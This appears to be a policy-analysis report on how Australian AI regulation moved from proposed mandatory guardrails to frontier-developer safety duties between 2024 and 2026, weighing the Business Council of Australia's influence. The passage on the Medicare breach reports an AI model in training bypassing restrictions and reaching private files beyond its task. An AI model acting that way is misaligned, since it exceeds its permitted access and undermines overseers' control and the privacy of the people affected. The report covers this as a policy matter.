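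The committee wrote that support for adapting existing laws came particularly from big technology companies, but the evidence it received was more varied. The public broadcaster SBS doubted that Australia needed a standalone law, and Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay wanted the government to use and adapt existing laws before regulating any remaining gaps. According to Swan, the Australian Human Rights Commission nevertheless told the department later that year that mandatory guardrails were urgent.

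Two senators from the opposition Coalition, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, disagreed with the recommendation. In their *Dissenting report*, they called an AI Act a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They expected an Act to reduce productivity. In support, they cited the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the technology group DIGI, but not the BCA. They also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace".

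Other members wanted the government to do more. Independent senator David Pocock supported every recommendation and asked for guardrails legislation in the next sitting period (*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, 2024). The Australian Greens thought the focus on high-risk AI left out many everyday uses and called for a national AI strategy.

The committee had a Labor chair, but it could not bind the government. The Australian Government (2026) did not respond until 1 April 2026, when it said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and did not adopt Option 3. The BCA had asked for this kind of approach, as had the Productivity Commission, ANZ and the Coalition senators. The submissions do not show whose advice ministers followed.

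## The 2025 retreat, the 2026 turn to binding rules, and the BCA's influence

In December 2025, fifteen months after proposing the mandatory guardrails, the government dropped them and ruled out a standalone AI Act. In November 2026 it announced binding safety rules again, this time only for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The 2025 decision gave the BCA much of what it wanted on regulation, but the evidence so far that the council caused it is circumstantial.

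### From the guardrails to the National AI Plan

Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, lost the industry portfolio after the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced him. The government had not yet chosen between the three legal options.

The following month the council published its own strategy, *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (2025), which proposed 16 actions in areas from skills to data centres. The council estimated that existing laws could deal with perhaps 80 per cent of potential AI problems, a figure it took from a Senate hearing rather than a review of the laws.

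The strategy also describes part of the council's 2024 submission, which recommended a "transparent and thorough review" of current legislation for AI-related gaps. The BCA thought the government had still not done this adequately. If a review found clear and compelling evidence of gaps, the council would accept a framework law like Option 2 for high-risk uses. This position was closer to that of other business groups than its 2023 arguments suggest, although the council wanted more proof before Parliament acted. It firmly opposed rules aimed at general-purpose models, which it considered the main mistake in the European Union's AI Act.

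In August 2025 the Productivity Commission published an interim report, *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*, which advised the government to pause the guardrails until it had completed a gap analysis. Bran Black welcomed the advice the same day in the Business Council of Australia's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, saying an alliance of nearly 30 industry groups backed it. He also accused the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union federation, of trying to cut Australia off from global technology change.

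On 2 December 2025 the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). In a joint statement, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, confirmed that the government would keep a light-touch approach based on existing law, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, the legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision not to implement the mandatory guardrails a "major reversal". Parker had co-written a 2024 submission in favour of an AI Act. The Plan's passages on preventing harm and on responsible business practice mention neither the guardrails nor an Act.

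The government kept established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and left each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. It was still considering some new laws, such as restrictions on apps that create fake nude images and reforms to deal with algorithmic bias. A Treasury review had found that consumer protections apply to AI products as they do to other goods and services, so the government planned only minor clarifications there. For business practice more generally, it relied on voluntary guidance. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025) of the law firm MinterEllison expected the government to look for places where existing laws needed strengthening, with a focus on high-risk AI.

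The main new safety spending was for an AI Safety Institute, which the Minister for Industry and Innovation (2025) had announced the month before. The Australian Government allocated the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute would test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but would not be a regulator. The government also announced a funding round for partnerships between businesses and researchers. Other AI programs it listed, such as a A$17 million network of centres helping small firms adopt AI, already existed.

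### How closely the Plan matched the BCA's requests

The table compares the council's main requests from June 2025 with the Plan. A text and data mining exception would let AI developers copy copyrighted works for training without the owners' permission.

| BCA request | National AI Plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing laws and amend them where gaps appear | Existing laws as the foundation, with targeted new laws where needed | Close |
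| Review current legislation thoroughly for AI gaps | Continuing assessment, including separate reviews of consumer law, health care and medical devices | Partial |
| Create an AI safety institute with statutory independence, joint industry funding and no regulatory role | A government institute that supports existing regulators | Partial |
| Reform copyright; the BCA cited European and British moves towards text and data mining exceptions | No text and data mining exception | Rejected |
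| Speed up approval of data centres | National principles for data centres, and possible coordination of approvals with the states | Partial |
| Appoint chief AI officers across government | A chief AI officer in every agency | Close |

The match between the BCA's position and government policy on existing laws matters most for the guardrails, but it is weak evidence of the BCA's influence because the Productivity Commission, ANZ and others had asked for much the same. The BCA's more distinctive requests would be better evidence, but the government refused the copyright exception and did not adopt joint funding for the safety institute. Chief AI officers are a closer match, but the BCA acknowledged that it had drawn its proposals for government agencies from United States memos, which Australian officials could also have read.

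The government did not credit the BCA in the Plan's explanation of its regulatory approach or in its 2026 reply to the Senate committee. This is only weak evidence against the BCA's influence, because governments rarely credit lobbyists in published policy and much lobbying happens in private. Ministers' meeting records or the department's advice to Ayres would be a better test.

### Other explanations for the retreat

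The Productivity Commission is at least as likely an influence as the BCA. It is the government's own adviser, and it published its recommendation four months before the Plan. Business groups may have helped persuade it, but it had already argued for relying on existing laws in 2024. The Commission wanted a pause while the government looked for gaps in those laws, but ministers departed from that advice by ruling out a standalone law.

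Another factor was the change of minister, which removed Husic, the proposal's main advocate, from the portfolio. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* described the standalone law as an approach he had pushed. His departure does not explain why his successor, Ayres, took a different view. At the launch, Ayres presented AI mainly as an industrial and economic opportunity, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks*.

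That emphasis fitted the government's wider concern with productivity and investment. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced data centre investments in Australia that could exceed A$100 billion, and the government wanted to attract more. Goldenfein and colleagues thought avoiding major legal change made sense given the Plan's economic goal. The BCA and other business groups had made the same economic argument, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the council's lobbying from that of a priority the government already held.

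There is less evidence of overseas pressure. The BCA pointed to a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, blamed regulation for holding back Europe's competitiveness. The government wanted its approach to fit with international frameworks and reduce friction for businesses, but it did not attribute the decision to demands from another country.

The BCA was therefore one of several organisations arguing for a similar approach, and it helped show that the Commission's advice had broad business support. This may have made the decision easier for ministers, but they might have made the same decision without the council.

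### Critics of the retreat

Unions had wanted legislated protections and a regulator with real powers since 2024. Canberra Daily reported that when the Plan came out, ACTU assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell nevertheless saw an important role for the AI Safety Institute in holding technology companies accountable. The Lowy Institute article called reliance on old laws a "structural gamble" and argued that Ayres had not explained how the government would manage risks that span privacy, competition, employment and national security.

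Before the Plan appeared, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety had tried to supply the missing gap analysis. Its *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), published in August, reported the views of 64 experts on whether current measures could cope with five threats from general-purpose AI. For the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, 86 per cent judged the measures inadequate, and for AI agents that take unauthorised actions, 80 per cent did. The experts gave opinions on how well the measures worked but did not review the law statute by statute, so this was not the legal analysis the BCA wanted. Within a year, however, the government had a practical example of an AI agent taking unauthorised actions.

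The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, later complained that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation". The criticism is partly fair because the Plan explains why existing laws are useful but does not answer the department's 2024 argument that these laws often apply too late and may not cover developers.

### The return to binding rules in July 2026

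In its March 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the government still defended its reliance on existing laws. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his department. The office would coordinate new national standards covering energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). The law firm Gadens reported in *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* that the standards would be mandatory and that the government planned to introduce legislation in early 2027.

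The July plan dealt more with the terms on which AI companies could invest in Australia than with the 2024 guardrails. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) predicted that data centres would face binding rules on energy and water, including a duty to underwrite new power supplies. Albanese also promised that artists would keep control of their work. In an interview, the Minister for Industry and Innovation said the legislation would let companies build large data centres and train frontier models "on Australia's terms". According to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*, the government said the standards would build on the National AI Plan, not replace it.

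For many everyday uses of AI, the government continued to rely on existing law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promised a separate set of consumer safety priorities, which ministers then announced. The Attorney-General's Department included among them a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The ADM+S Centre thought most of these priorities were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. The law firm Lander & Rogers concluded that AI regulation was back on the agenda, but in a more targeted form than in 2024.

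SBS News reported a "doomed to failure" warning from within Labor and included comments from Husic. The disagreement within the party continued after he lost his portfolio.

In a speech to the BCA about the framework on 25 August, Albanese said that Australia wanted investment in frontier AI and large data centres but had to protect the industry's social licence, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). The speech shows that the council had access to the prime minister, but not that he took its advice. He had already promised mandatory standards by then.

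### The Medicare breach and the November announcement

In June 2026 an OpenAI model, still in training, got into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was searching for health statistics, but bypassed restrictions and reached a section that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) reported that the breach did not compromise personal data. Albanese described its direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

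The breach cannot explain the July announcement, because the government did not yet know about it. It does help to explain why safety became a much larger part of the standards. The government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced new duties for frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that these companies would have to:

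- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the model evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also recommended that agencies consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The government accepted that recommendation, which commits it to considering the offence but not necessarily to creating it.

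The size of the penalties will determine how much pressure the regulator can apply. Olivia Shen, an expert in national security and AI, suggested to the news agency AAP that the government might look to its planned duty of care for social media companies, which carries fines of up to A$109.2 million. The largest AI developers could easily absorb such a fine. Shen also pointed out that companies could leave a small market like Australia if they thought the risk was too high. The government still hoped to attract their investment, which gave it a reason to avoid very high penalties as well as very low ones.

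No bill existed at the time of the announcement. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing one, although in July it had aimed for early 2027. Later in November, parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations, including support for an AI safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

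Unions welcomed the change. The ACTU argued in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* that the Medicare breach proved AI companies could not regulate themselves. It also raised the problem of large employers using AI to cut jobs and intensify work, which the new safety duties would not address. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked how the government would ensure the people testing the models had the necessary skills.

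Xinhua, The Straits Times and The Queenslander reported the announcement without including a response from the BCA. Its 2025 strategy suggests it might have mixed views. The new duties apply to developers of powerful models, a kind of regulation the BCA had told the government to avoid, and they come with a new regulator. But most large Australian employers would have no direct obligations.

### How the new rules differ from Option 3

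Option 3 would have imposed duties on both a bank that used AI to assess home loans and the company that supplied the system. The safety rules announced in November would cover neither unless the supplier was itself a frontier developer. A bank that built its system on a frontier model might benefit from the developer's safety testing, but a rejected applicant would gain no new right to an explanation or a complaints process. The new privacy duty on automated decisions will only require organisations to describe certain decisions in their privacy policies, much less than the guardrails would have required.

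In some respects, however, the November plan is stricter on the most advanced developers than the 2024 proposals were. It calls for independent evaluation, whereas the department had left open the possibility of developers assessing their own compliance. It would also require developers to report incidents to the government, while the guardrails would have had deployers report them to developers.

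The government has therefore changed its position more on whether AI needs its own law than on which businesses to regulate. Eleven months after rejecting a standalone AI law, it promised AI-specific legislation with a dedicated regulator, two of the main features of Option 3. It has not revived binding guardrails for the thousands of ordinary businesses that might use AI to hire staff, approve loans or make other high-risk decisions. It is also unclear how many developers the law will cover, because the government describes frontier companies as those developing the most technologically advanced models but has not yet said what the threshold will be.
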